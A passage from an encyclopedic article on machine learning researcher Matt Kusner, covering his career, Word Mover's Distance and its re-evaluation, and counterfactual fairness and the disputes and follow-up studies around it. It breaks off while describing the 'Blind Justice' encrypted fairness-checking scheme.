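# Matt Kusner: career and research in machine learning

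## Career and doctoral research

Matt J. Kusner is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the study of how computers can learn rules from examples. At Polytechnique Montréal he is an associate professor of computer and software engineering, and he is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. In 2025 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) appointed him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a position that provides dedicated research funding. His best-known paper, "Counterfactual Fairness" (2017), defines a fair prediction using a causal model.

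Kusner now works at Polytechnique Montréal. His current home page and his entry in Polytechnique's directory, *Matthew Joseph Kusner*, both list University College London (UCL) as a previous post, but some web pages, including an older biography on his own site, still place him there.

### Posts and awards

Kusner earned a BA in computer science and mathematics at Macalester College, then completed a PhD in computer science at Washington University in St. Louis in 2016 under Kilian Weinberger. His dissertation won the university's Turner Dissertation Award, which, according to Mila's *Matt Kusner*, goes to the best doctoral dissertation in computer science and engineering.

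He moved from St. Louis to London to join the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, in its first group of research fellows. He held the fellowship from 2016 to 2018, according to his CIFAR profile, *Matt J. Kusner*. The call for applicants, reproduced in CPHC's *Alan Turing Fellowships*, explained that fellows would work at the institute's hub in the British Library but be formally employed by one of its five founding universities. That would explain why *Supervised Word Mover's Distance*, a 2016 paper by Huang, Guo and colleagues, lists Kusner under both the Turing Institute and the University of Warwick.

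He then became an associate professor at the University of Oxford, with a tutorial fellowship at Jesus College, and later an associate professor at UCL. His biographies list these posts in order but don't give years. UCL submitted *From word embeddings to document distances* (2015), a paper he had written as a doctoral student, to the 2021 round of the UK's national assessment of university research, which suggests that he was on its staff by then.

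Kusner held a Royal Society Leverhulme Trust Senior Research Fellowship in 2024–2025. The Royal Society describes the scheme as offering up to a year of full-time research, free of teaching and administration. He became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025. Mila's announcement, *Professor Matt Kusner Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, lists privacy, regulation and the evaluation of machine learning among the subjects he planned to pursue. Privacy had been one of his research interests since graduate school.

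### Collaborators

Weinberger co-authored nearly everything Kusner published between 2013 and 2016. Weinberger was at Washington University for most of that time and at Cornell by the end. Kusner began his fairness research in 2017, during his Turing fellowship, with Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva. He published papers with Russell in 2017 and 2019, and wrote with Loftus until 2020, when the two published a comment in *Nature* on the long road to fairer algorithms.

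Of the four, Silva has collaborated with Kusner the longest, with more than a dozen joint papers from 2017 to 2025, most of them on estimating causes and effects from data. Niki Kilbertus co-wrote a 2018 paper with Kusner on checking fairness while sensitive attributes stay encrypted. The two wrote three more papers together through 2023, all with Silva.

### The thesis: cost, space and privacy

Most of Kusner's research concerns predictors, which are rules learned from past data that output an estimate or decision for a new case, such as whether an email is spam. The past cases are the predictor's training data, and the recorded facts about each case are its features. Academic researchers tend to judge predictors by accuracy. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning in the Real World: Constraints on Cost, Space, and Privacy*, Kusner (2016) argued that practitioners must also work within such constraints,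 and that methods should be designed for them from the start.

Cost here means the resources needed to make a prediction, usually time. A web search engine must return results in under a second, and obtaining the features can use up most of that time. A page's click-through rate is quick to look up, but judging its overall quality may take much longer. Kusner illustrated the trade-off between cost and accuracy with a spam filter with 57 available features, each assigned a cost of one unit. A version using 53 of them misclassified 7.3 per cent of its training emails. As he raised the penalty on cost, the filter shrank to 31 features with 9.1 per cent error, and finally to 4 features with 19.2 per cent.

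A filter of this kind looks up the same features for every email, including the easy ones. A tree of classifiers (predictors whose output is a category) needs fewer lookups. Each node holds a small classifier with its own selection of features. A case's score at each node determines which branch it takes, and the last node on its path classifies it. Each feature is looked up only the first time it is used on that path, and later nodes can reuse it. Zhixiang Xu, Kusner, Weinberger and others had published such a tree in 2013, but it was difficult to train because adjusting one node changed which cases reached all the nodes below it.

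The thesis includes a simpler version, the Approximately Submodular Tree of Classifiers. The algorithm works from the top of the tree down, one node at a time. At each node, it repeatedly adds the feature that improves the fit most per unit of cost until the node's budget runs out. It then sets the threshold to send half of the training cases each way.

Picking features greedily like this can fail when two features are useless separately but informative together, because the algorithm will miss both. This cannot happen if the measure of fit is submodular, meaning that a new feature always helps a small set at least as much as it helps a larger set containing the small one. In practice, fit is only approximately submodular. If a number r between 0 and 1 measures how close it is, the greedy algorithm guarantees a fit better than (1 − e^(−r)) times that of the best possible set at the same cost,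 which is about 63 per cent when r = 1.

On a Yahoo search-ranking dataset with 519 features that took varying amounts of computation to extract, the new tree ranked pages about as well as the old one. It trained between 6.6 and 119 times faster, with the biggest gains at the smallest budgets. On a smaller image dataset, however, it trained more slowly than the old tree at the three largest budgets. Kusner noted that the guarantee does not hold when engineers preprocess the features, which is common in web search.

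Space is the limiting resource on phones, drones and other small devices. It is a particular problem for the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which stores all of its training data and labels a new case by majority vote among the k stored cases most similar to it. Stochastic Neighbor Compression, which Kusner first published in 2014, replaces the stored cases with a far smaller set of artificial ones. The algorithm draws a random sample of the training data, keeps the labels fixed, and moves the sampled points until they classify the original data well. The difficulty is that a point's nearest neighbour changes in sudden jumps, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. So the method uses a smooth substitute, in which training case x_i picks artificial case z_j as its neighbour with probability

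p_ij = exp(−γ²‖x_i − z_j‖²) / Σ_k exp(−γ²‖x_i − z_k‖²).

The constant γ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The probability that x_i gets the right label, p_i, is the sum of p_ij over the artificial cases that have that label. The algorithm moves the artificial cases to minimize the total of −log p_i.

Kusner tried this on seven datasets, including faces, spoken letters and census records. With a compressed set only 4 per cent the size of the original, the rule made fewer errors on four of the seven than it did with the full training data, and exhaustive searches ran 19 to 36 times faster. He explained the improvement by suggesting that the artificial points draw a smoother boundary between categories. An experiment with deliberately corrupted labels supports this: errors under the ordinary rule rose roughly in proportion to the corruption, but they rose much less with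 the compressed sets. Compression reduced accuracy somewhat on two datasets, one of web pages and one of forest cover. He had no theorem for how far a dataset can be compressed before it loses accuracy, and listed this as future work.

Kusner's research on privacy involves the problem of telling which of two recorded quantities causes the other, such as how much people use Facebook and how depressed they are. The additive noise model, an existing method, assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise unrelated to the cause. An analyst fits one curve predicting depression from Facebook use and another predicting Facebook use from depression, then scores how strongly each curve's errors depend on its input. In the true direction the errors should be unrelated to the input, so the analyst chooses the direction with the lower score.

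Publishing the result could give away something about a participant. Differential privacy, a standard safeguard, puts a limit on this: changing one person's record may raise the probability of any published output by a factor of at most e^ε, sometimes with a small extra allowance. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. One achieves it by adding random noise scaled to the largest change that a single record could cause. Kusner worked out that largest change for several dependence scores. For Kendall's τ, which compares the rank order of two lists, it is at most 4/m, where m is the number of test records, so a large study needs little noise. He also showed that the noisy scores favour the same direction as the exact ones with probability

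1 − [(g + 2σ) / 4σ] · e^(−g/σ),

where g is the gap between the two exact scores and σ is the scale of the noise. When the gap equals the noise scale, the verdict flips about 28 per cent of the time. When the gap is five times as large, it flips about 1 per cent of the time.

He tested the method on ten datasets of roughly 7,800 records each. At ε = 1, Kendall's τ gave nearly the same answers with noise as without. On four of the datasets, however, the exact method chose the wrong direction every time, and the private version made the same error. Another score, HSIC, was right every time on five datasets without noise, but at ε = 1 its success rate fell to 66 per cent on one of those and to 52 per cent, close to chance, on another. Kusner's claim that privacy came without noticeable loss of accuracy is fair for the rank-based scores but too generous for HSIC. The method also assumes that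 no third factor influences both quantities. In 2019 he studied what happens when that assumption fails in the setting of fairness.

In 2015, Kusner published another paper on differential privacy with Jacob Gardner, Roman Garnett and Weinberger. It dealt with Bayesian optimization, a technique for tuning a predictor's settings in few trials.

### Word Mover's Distance

Another product of the St. Louis years was a way to measure how different two texts are. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, called it the Word Mover's Distance. (Polytechnique's directory dates the paper to July 2025, ten years late; Kusner and colleagues presented it at the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning.)

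Counting words was, and still is, a common way to compare documents. The paper illustrates a weakness of this method with a pair of sentences. One is "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois", and the other, from a separate document, is "The President greets the press in Chicago". They report much the same event but share no words apart from filler words, so comparing word counts makes them look as different as two sentences on unrelated subjects.

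Word embeddings offer a way round this. A word embedding is a list of numbers standing for a word, arranged so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Kusner and colleagues took theirs from word2vec, a publicly available model trained on about 100 billion words. To compare two documents, one first discards filler words such as "the" and looks up the embedding of each word that remains. Each word then gets a weight equal to its share of the document, so that in a document of four different words each has weight 0.25. The cost of turning one word into another is the straight-line distance between their embeddings. What remains is to find the cheapest way to move all the weight of the first document onto the words of the second. In symbols, the distance between the documents is the smallest possible value of

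Σ_ij T_ij · c(i, j),

where c(i, j) is the distance between words i and j, and T_ij is the amount of weight that travels from i to j. The amounts leaving each word must add up to its weight in the first document, and the amounts arriving at each word to its weight in the second. This is a case of the earth mover's distance, an old transport problem for which fast solvers already existed.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. One document consists of the words "cat" and "sleeps", the other of "kitten" and "naps", and every word has weight 0.5. Suppose the distances between the embeddings are these:

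| | kitten | naps |
|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **sleeps** | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Moving "cat" onto "kitten" and "sleeps" onto "naps" gives a total of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The opposite pairing gives 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25. Splitting a word's weight between two destinations would here give a total between those two, so the distance is the smallest total, 0.9. With real embeddings, Kusner and colleagues got a distance of 1.07 between the Obama and President sentences, and 1.63 between the President sentence and one about a band giving a concert in Japan.

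The exact calculation is slow because its running time grows a little faster than the cube of the number of different words. To speed up searches, Kusner and his co-authors added two quick underestimates of the distance. One compares only the average embedding of each document. The other matches every word to its nearest counterpart, even if that counterpart receives too much weight. The search can skip any document that the second underestimate already places too far away to be among the nearest neighbours. On some datasets, this ruled out up to 95 per cent of documents.

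The paper's experiments used the k-nearest-neighbour rule on eight collections of labelled text: BBC sports articles, tweets, recipes, medical abstracts, sentences from academic papers, Amazon reviews and two sets of news articles. The training sets ran from 517 to 11,293 documents. The seven baselines included plain word counts, TF-IDF (which gives less weight to words that occur in many documents) and topic models. Word Mover's Distance had the lowest error on six of the eight tasks. Its error was about a tenth as high as that of plain word counts on the academic sentences, and about a fifth as high on the sports articles.

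Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021) questioned those margins in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*. They reran the comparison on the same data and traced most of the gap to one preparation step. Word Mover's Distance converts word counts into shares of the document, but the 2015 experiments used raw counts for the baselines, so a long and a short article on the same subject looked far apart because of their length alone. When Sato and colleagues converted the baselines' counts into shares too, TF-IDF beat Word Mover's Distance on five of the eight datasets, and even plain word counts beat it on two. They also found duplicate documents in the datasets, some appearing in both the training and test data and some with contradictory labels.

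Sato and colleagues proved that word counts, prepared in this way, are themselves a Word Mover's Distance in which every pair of different words is equally far apart. Any difference in performance between plain counts and the original method therefore measures what the embeddings contribute. For classifying documents, they contributed little. Where the method still beat the simple baselines, its advantage was between two and eight per cent, and it needed much more computation. Sato and colleagues did not retest the other five baselines, but TF-IDF won on five of the eight datasets, so the method's 2015 result of six wins in eight cannot hold.

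The idea still spread widely. Researchers have used Word Mover's Distance to score machine-generated text and to build topic models, and in 2016 Huang and colleagues, including Kusner and Weinberger, extended it to learn from labelled documents. By the time of the re-evaluation, systems based on neural language models, such as DPR and ColBERT, had become the popular choice for finding relevant texts. Sato and colleagues still saw a use for Word Mover's Distance on small devices and in languages with little labelled data, because DPR needed about 1,000 training examples and had to run a large neural network, while Word Mover's Distance needs only a table of embeddings.

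## The definition of counterfactual fairness and the dispute over it

A predictor trained on past decisions can pick up the prejudice in them. If a bank spent years turning down good applicants of one race, a rule learned from its files will tend to do the same. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva explained in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that removing race from the inputs doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining inputs may themselves depend on race. Where housing is segregated, for example, an address reveals a good deal about a person's race, so a rule that doesn't use race can still treat people differently because of it. They wanted a definition of fairness that takes into account how the other inputs came to depend on race.

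### The definition

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not discriminate. The user decides which traits to protect and must also supply a causal model, a set of equations describing which variables, including unobserved background factors, cause which others. The user can then work out a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same individual, according to the model, if one variable had been different.

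The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first, abduction, is to infer a person's background factors, or at least how probable each value is, from the recorded facts about them. The second, action, is to change the protected attribute. The third, prediction, is to use the remaining equations and the same background factors to calculate what else would have changed.

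Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that an individual's prediction keep the same distribution had their protected attribute been different. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Here A is the protected attribute, X stands for the other recorded facts, U for the background factors, and Ŷ(a′, U) for the prediction the person would get with the attribute set to a′. Both sides are conditional on the same facts because both concern the same actual person. A weaker rule would require only that changing everyone's race leave the average prediction alone. Kusner and his co-authors rejected that rule because it would permit strong discrimination against half the population, provided the other half enjoyed an equal advantage.

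"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accident risk. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. To use invented numbers, let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for other drivers, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, and let X = A + U be the strength of their preference for red cars. The true risk is Y = U.

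For example, a driver might have A = 1 and U = 2. The insurer sees A = 1 and X = 3, and infers by subtraction that U = 2. It then sets A to 0 and recalculates X, which comes to 2.

| | Actual (A = 1) | Counterfactual (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for red cars, X | 3 | 2 |
| Prediction from X alone | 3 | 2 |
| Prediction from X − A | 2 | 2 |

The predictor that ignores race penalizes this driver for it, while the fair one uses race to cancel its effect on X. Kusner and his co-authors proved that in a linear model of this shape, ordinary least-squares regression on both X and A produces the fair predictor. But including race does not always make a predictor fair. In their second example, race affects where people live, and heavier policing produces more arrests in some neighbourhoods. Because the neighbourhood itself influences the outcome, a regression on race and neighbourhood is unfair.

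The paper's Lemma 1 gives a more reliable method. It states that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute, meaning variables that the attribute does not affect, either directly or through other variables. Changing the attribute does not change these variables, which include the background factors, so a prediction based only on them stays the same.

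The paper's algorithm, FairLearning, follows from this. For each person in the training data, it draws many plausible values of the background factors based on that person's recorded data. It then trains an ordinary predictor on those values and on any recorded non-descendants. For a new case, it averages the predictions over fresh draws.

How much information the predictor can use depends on how much the modeller is willing to assume:

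- **Level 1** uses only recorded non-descendants. It requires little causal knowledge, but few such variables may exist.
- **Level 2** adds hidden variables, chosen from knowledge of the subject, that influence the recorded ones with some randomness.
- **Level 3** assumes exact equations. A recorded variable might equal a function of its causes plus an error term, for instance, and the predictor uses the error term. The red-car calculation is of this type.

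### The law school study

Kusner and his co-authors tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They aimed to predict a student's first-year average grade from an entrance exam score (the LSAT) and an earlier grade average, without bias by race or sex. They trained on 80 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. They believed that race and sex affected both scores, so they had no variables to use at Level 1.

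For Level 2, they assumed a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, that is independent of race and sex and influences both scores and the first-year grade. For Level 3, they predicted each score from race and sex and kept the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions typically fall from the actual grade.

| Inputs to the predictor | Error |
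|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex omitted | 0.894 |
| Additive error terms (Level 3) | 0.918 |
| Latent knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors had errors about 5 and 6 per cent higher than the one with every feature. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, later derived the smallest possible cost of this kind. For a protected attribute with two values, exact counterfactual fairness raises the mean squared error by at least

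σ² · E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²],

where σ² is the variance of A and the outer average runs over the background factors. The difference inside the square is how much the attribute changes the outcome for people who are otherwise alike. In the red-car case it is zero, so fairness costs nothing. If the true risk were U + 0.5A and half of all drivers had A = 1, the cost would be 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. The formula assumes that U is independent of A and that the recorded facts pin it down exactly. In the law school models race and sex affect the first-year grade directly, which is why a fair predictor has to lose some accuracy there.

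A counterfactually fair score is less accurate at predicting grades that the four authors considered biased in the first place, but a student still has to earn those grades. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) wrote that a fair score may help to admit a student who then fails because of the same disadvantages, a criticism he regarded as more fundamental than the technical ones. He suggested that an ordinary prediction could screen out extreme cases before fair scores rank the rest. He also wanted institutions to bear more of the burden of failure, for example through easier transfers between programmes.

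Kusner and his co-authors also checked whether the two ordinary predictors were fair. They fitted the Level 2 model to the data, used it to generate students with their actual race and sex and with one of the two altered, and compared the predicted grades. Altering race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the one that omitted race and sex. Altering sex made almost no difference, because the fitted model had only weak links from sex to the two scores.

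This check assumed that the fitted model was true, so it cannot validate it. If "knowledge" as the model defines it does not exist, or is not independent of race, the comparison is weak evidence about real students. Kusner and his co-authors replied in an appendix that researchers normally assess causal methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the study as a demonstration. They also acknowledged that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and said that modellers should treat them as provisional. In a companion paper they proposed a way to satisfy several competing models at once.

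### Is it basically demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each protected group. Anyone can check it by comparing the groups' predictions, without a causal model. Critics object that it can permit plainly unfair treatment of individuals. Kusner and colleagues noted in their appendix that if the recorded facts determine the background factors exactly, a counterfactually fair predictor built from those factors also satisfies demographic parity.

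Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, went further and argued that each criterion implies the other. To derive parity from counterfactual fairness, they assumed that background factors are independent of the protected attribute. These factors then have the same distribution in every group, so if each person's prediction has the same distribution under either value of the attribute, the group averages match.

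For the other direction, they took any predictor that satisfies parity and defined the background factor as its output. The new predictor repeats that output. Changing the attribute does not change the output, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair under what they called a trivial causal model.

Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school study with two simple methods that convert a person's standing within their group into the same standing in the whole population. These had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the latent-knowledge method, and all three passed a statistical test for parity. The Level 3 predictor had a lower error, 0.908, but failed the test. Within each group, the simple methods ranked students in the same order as an unconstrained predictor, while the latent-knowledge method changed the order. Rosenblatt and Witter thought a stable order would make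 fair algorithms easier to trust.

Silva answered that neither criterion implies the other. He accepted the argument from counterfactual fairness to parity for predictors that use only independent background factors, but the definition allows more than that. A predictor could use the race of an applicant's mother, for example, since changing the applicant's own race would not alter it. Such a predictor would be counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's race and would still give the groups different predictions. (The 2017 paper recommends protecting the mother's race as well in such a case.)

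He gave a counterexample to the opposite direction, the claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Suppose that test scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and that a predictor outputs how many standard deviations a person is above their own group's average. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Now consider someone who is 2 standard deviations above average in one group. How far above average they would have been in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's scores in the two scenarios. If ρ = 1, they would still have been 2 standard deviations above. If ρ = 0.5, they would have been 1 above on average, with some variation, so the prediction would have been different. No dataset can reveal ρ, because nobody has a score in both scenarios.

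This problem is easy to miss in the equation X = A + U, which keeps U the same in both scenarios and so amounts to setting ρ = 1. In Silva's view, this causal assumption is what makes the predictor X − A counterfactually fair in the red-car case. An analyst who enforced parity with a linear rule would also find X − A, and might credit parity instead.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), a review by the same four authors, gives a simpler counterexample. Half the population gets a favourable prediction only if A = 1, and the other half only if A = 0. Half the predictions in each group are then favourable, yet every person would get the opposite result if their attribute changed. The review used this example against a different criterion, but it works equally well against parity.

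Silva co-wrote the 2017 paper and thanked Kusner for comments on his reply, so he is hardly a neutral judge. His counterexample is still valid, and it applies to one of Rosenblatt and Witter's simple methods, which rescales scores by group average and spread. They had acknowledged that a predictor with parity may fail counterfactual fairness once a causal model has been chosen. Their theorem depends on the freedom to choose the model afterwards, which a modeller who has to defend the model on its merits does not have. Their practical point is stronger. When the data cannot determine ρ, a user who gives up accuracy to use the causal method gets an untestable guarantee of fairness to individuals.

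Silva was less impressed by the argument about order. He argued that methods that use different information should rank students differently when grades are this hard to predict, and he found that even the unconstrained predictor's ranking matched actual grades poorly.

In May 2026, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues made the relationship more exact in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They studied a Level 2 model in which the recorded facts reveal a student's ability, and the counterfactual draws fresh random noise. In this model, counterfactual fairness means demographic parity among students of equal ability, which is stricter than parity overall. On the law school data, a method that enforced only overall parity left 8.8 per cent of the original counterfactual unfairness, while their own method left 0.9 per cent with almost the same accuracy. Like the 2017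 check, these figures depend on an estimate of a hidden variable.

Where the two criteria coincide, counterfactual fairness shares a known weakness of parity. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6 per cent of the women, although individual departments admitted both at about the same rate. More women had applied to the most selective departments. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears within the subgroups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in this example if there is no confounding. Admissions that were even-handed within each department would then fail both criteria.

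The 2017 appendix gives a path-dependent version of the definition for such cases, which lets the user accept some routes of influence, such as the one from sex through choice of department, and forbid others. Loftus and colleagues acknowledged that deciding which routes to accept is a value judgement, since upbringing and social expectations shape which department a person chooses.

### Can race be a cause?

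Another objection concerns what it means to imagine the same person with a different race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argued that the answer depends on what race is. If it is a biological trait, one can perhaps imagine switching it, but they consider that view scientifically outdated. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to switch. Social constructivists hold that history and political power created racial categories, so a person's race is closely connected to their place in society. Kasirzadeh and Smart concluded that counterfactual fairness may be workable only on the biological view.

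In the 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes, calling it "counterproductive" to claim that they cannot be. They treated a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible separately even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters can vary how employers perceive an applicant's race by randomizing the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart explicitly rejected this defence. They saw it as a justification for assumptions that happen to suit causal modelling, and noted that people also disagree on how to perceive race.

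They base part of their case on a misreading of the definition. They describe it as holding everything about a person fixed except race, and their version of the formula conditions on A = a on one side and A = a′ on the other. The original conditions on A = a on both sides and lets everything that race influences change with it, including the preference for red cars. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) treats this as a strength of the definition because, if race is a social construct that influences a person's other attributes, those attributes should change when race does.

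Loftus and colleagues had also offered a more modest reading of the counterfactual, as a comparison between two hypothetical individuals who share the same background factors but differ in race. This avoids the puzzle of one person having two races, but it still requires specifying what the two individuals have in common. Silva dismissed the objection in a footnote as an "old favorite zombie" and referred readers to other literature.

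Philosophers and social scientists have since given fuller answers. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) compared race to a colour category. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though every red object is also some particular shade. In the same way, race can cause worse treatment through the more specific social and physical features that make it up. Modellers then have to state which features those are, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this involves moral judgement.

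Whether other traits are held equal or allowed to vary with race can change a finding. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) asks how one decision-maker would respond to two different people, which avoids having to imagine the same person as another race. For example, a researcher could compare a prosecutor's charging decisions for a Black and a white person arrested in the same poor neighbourhood, or for two people each arrested in a neighbourhood typical of their group. In his account, both comparisons measure legitimate causal effects. When he reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when other traits were held equal, but did when those traits varied with ethnicity.

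Whether a neighbourhood is part of race or an effect of it matters less for counterfactual fairness, because in both cases it would change along with race. The predictor needs something that would have stayed the same, such as the knowledge variable in the law school model. Kasirzadeh and Smart asked how a modeller could know what would stay the same, and the 2017 paper leaves that to the modeller's knowledge of the subject.

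## Later fairness studies with Loftus, Russell, Silva and Kilbertus

A counterfactually fair predictor depends on a causal model that nobody can fully check. Kusner and his co-authors returned to this problem in a 2017 paper on competing models and a 2019 paper on hidden influences. A 2018 paper examined how to check a predictor for fairness when people don't want to disclose their race or sex, and a second 2019 paper examined how to distribute a benefit fairly when helping one person affects another. All four papers used real records, and the 2018 paper also used synthetic data. None reports a trial in a working system. Their results about counterfactuals or the effects of a policy are simulations from a fitted model.

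### Competing causal models

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, gave the example of a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job may leave less time to study. Experts who agree on this could still disagree about whether race affects study hours in other ways, or whether a job affects graduation directly. A believer in strict meritocracy might object to adjusting study hours at all. Each view implies a different causal model, and a predictor that is fair under one may be unfair under another.

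Exact fairness under every model is usually too strict a requirement. In an invented variation on the red-car example, two experts agree that a driver's preference for red cars, X, depends on race, A, and aggressiveness, U. One believes that X = A + U, the other that X = 2A + U. Changing A from 0 to 1 therefore raises X by 1 in the first model and by 2 in the second. A predictor of the form wX + vA is exactly fair under both only if w + v = 0 and 2w + v = 0, so w and v must both be zero and every driver gets the same prediction. But if the experts will tolerate a change in the prediction of up to 0.25, they can use 0.5X − 0.75A, whose output changes by −0.25 in the first model and by +0.25 in the second.

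Russell and his co-authors put this tolerance into a relaxed definition. A predictor is approximately fair under a model if, for every person,

P(|f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ,

where f(a) and f(a′) are the person's predictions under two values of the protected attribute. The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable change, and δ, the acceptable probability of a larger one.

The training algorithm minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty for unfairness, summed over all the models. For each person and model, the penalty is max{0, |f(a) − f(a′)| − ε}, so changes within the tolerance, ε, add no penalty. A multiplier, λ, weights the penalty. In the experiments, Russell and colleagues used the smallest λ at which 95 per cent of people met the condition under both models. They did not average the fair predictors from the different models, because the average could be badly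 unfair under any one of them. Unlike the original method, their predictor needs no estimate of a new applicant's background factors.

They tested it on the law school survey, using only Black and white students and the two causal models from "Counterfactual Fairness". They also tested it by predicting which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, using records released by the news organisation ProPublica. The two models for these records differed in whether they included certain causal links.

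On the law school data, the error rose as ε shrank. On the Florida records, even with a small δ, both a linear predictor and a neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained predictor as ε grew. The paper plots the loss of accuracy as curves, without a summary figure. Some of the settings offer weak protection. At δ = 0.5, the loosest one plotted, a prediction may change by more than ε with a probability of one half, and even that condition need not hold for 5 per cent of people.

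*When Worlds Collide* (2017) appeared at the machine learning conference NIPS, which also published its peer reviews. One reviewer called the work an important theoretical advance. Another objected that the user must still supply a list of fully specified models. The four authors replied that these could come from experts or from algorithms that infer causal structure from data. The reviewer answered that such algorithms almost never settle on a single structure, and do not supply the equations even when they do. The need for fully specified models seriously limits the method. It can help when each side of a dispute can write down its model, but it does not protect against an influence that neither side has thought of.

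### Unmeasured confounding

Unmeasured confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences two or more variables. For example, family income might raise both a law student's earlier grades and their LSAT score. A model that omits income could give a wrong estimate of how one affects the other, and therefore produce wrong counterfactuals. Researchers usually cannot tell from the data how strong such a factor is. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) therefore calculated how unfair a predictor could be for a given strength of confounding. Statisticians have used this kind of reasoning at least since Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

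They measured the strength as a correlation, p, between the error terms of two variables, which are the parts of each that the causal model leaves unexplained. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the causal model on the assumption that p = 0, and train a fair predictor on its error terms.
2. Fit the causal model again with the correlation set to p.
3. Use the second model to work out each student's scores had their race been different.
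4. Compute error terms for these scores with the first model, and feed them to the predictor.

If the first model is correct, each student's prediction stays the same. Otherwise, the average squared change measures the counterfactual unfairness:

CFU = (1/n) Σ_i (f_i − f_i′)².

A user can also start with an unacceptable level of unfairness, find the smallest correlation that produces it, and ask an expert whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible.

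With three or more features, there are several correlations to set, and it may not be possible to maximise them all at once. For example, if one error term has correlation p with each of two others, and those two are uncorrelated, p cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that searches for the most harmful combination within a chosen limit. It may stop at a combination that is only the worst among nearby ones, and so underestimate the true worst case.

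They applied the two-variable method to the law school data, and the general one to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. From the survey, they predicted employees' overall health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. The resulting curves had a similar shape on both datasets. Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, levelled off, and rose again at the end. On the law school data, the fairly flat stretch ran from about 0.1 to 0.9. Kilbertus and his co-authors suspected that the first rise came from a small error in the model's form and the last from numerical instability, which would mean that hidden factors explain only part of the curve.

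They also reported that, at every correlation they tried, the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that omitted it. But they scored the two kinds of predictor differently. They scored the fair predictor by how much its output changed when race changed, and the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs differed from the fair predictor's. An ordinary predictor that added the same amount to every fair prediction would therefore count as unfair, even though changing someone's race would not change its output. The experiments covered only hidden factors shared by the features, and none that also influenced race.

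### Checking fairness on encrypted data

Even a simple comparison between groups requires knowing who belongs to each. But people may not want to tell a lender their ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the collection of some sensitive attributes. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues proposed a way to train and check predictors without anyone seeing these attributes.

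Their scheme involves users, a modeller and a regulator. The modeller, such as a bank, builds a predictor that needs the users' data, and wants to keep the predictor secret. The regulator, such as an anti-discrimination agency, wants to make sure the predictor is fair. Users send their ordinary data openly to the modeller for training, or to the regulator for a check. They split each protected attribute into two numbers and send one to the modeller and the other to the regulator.

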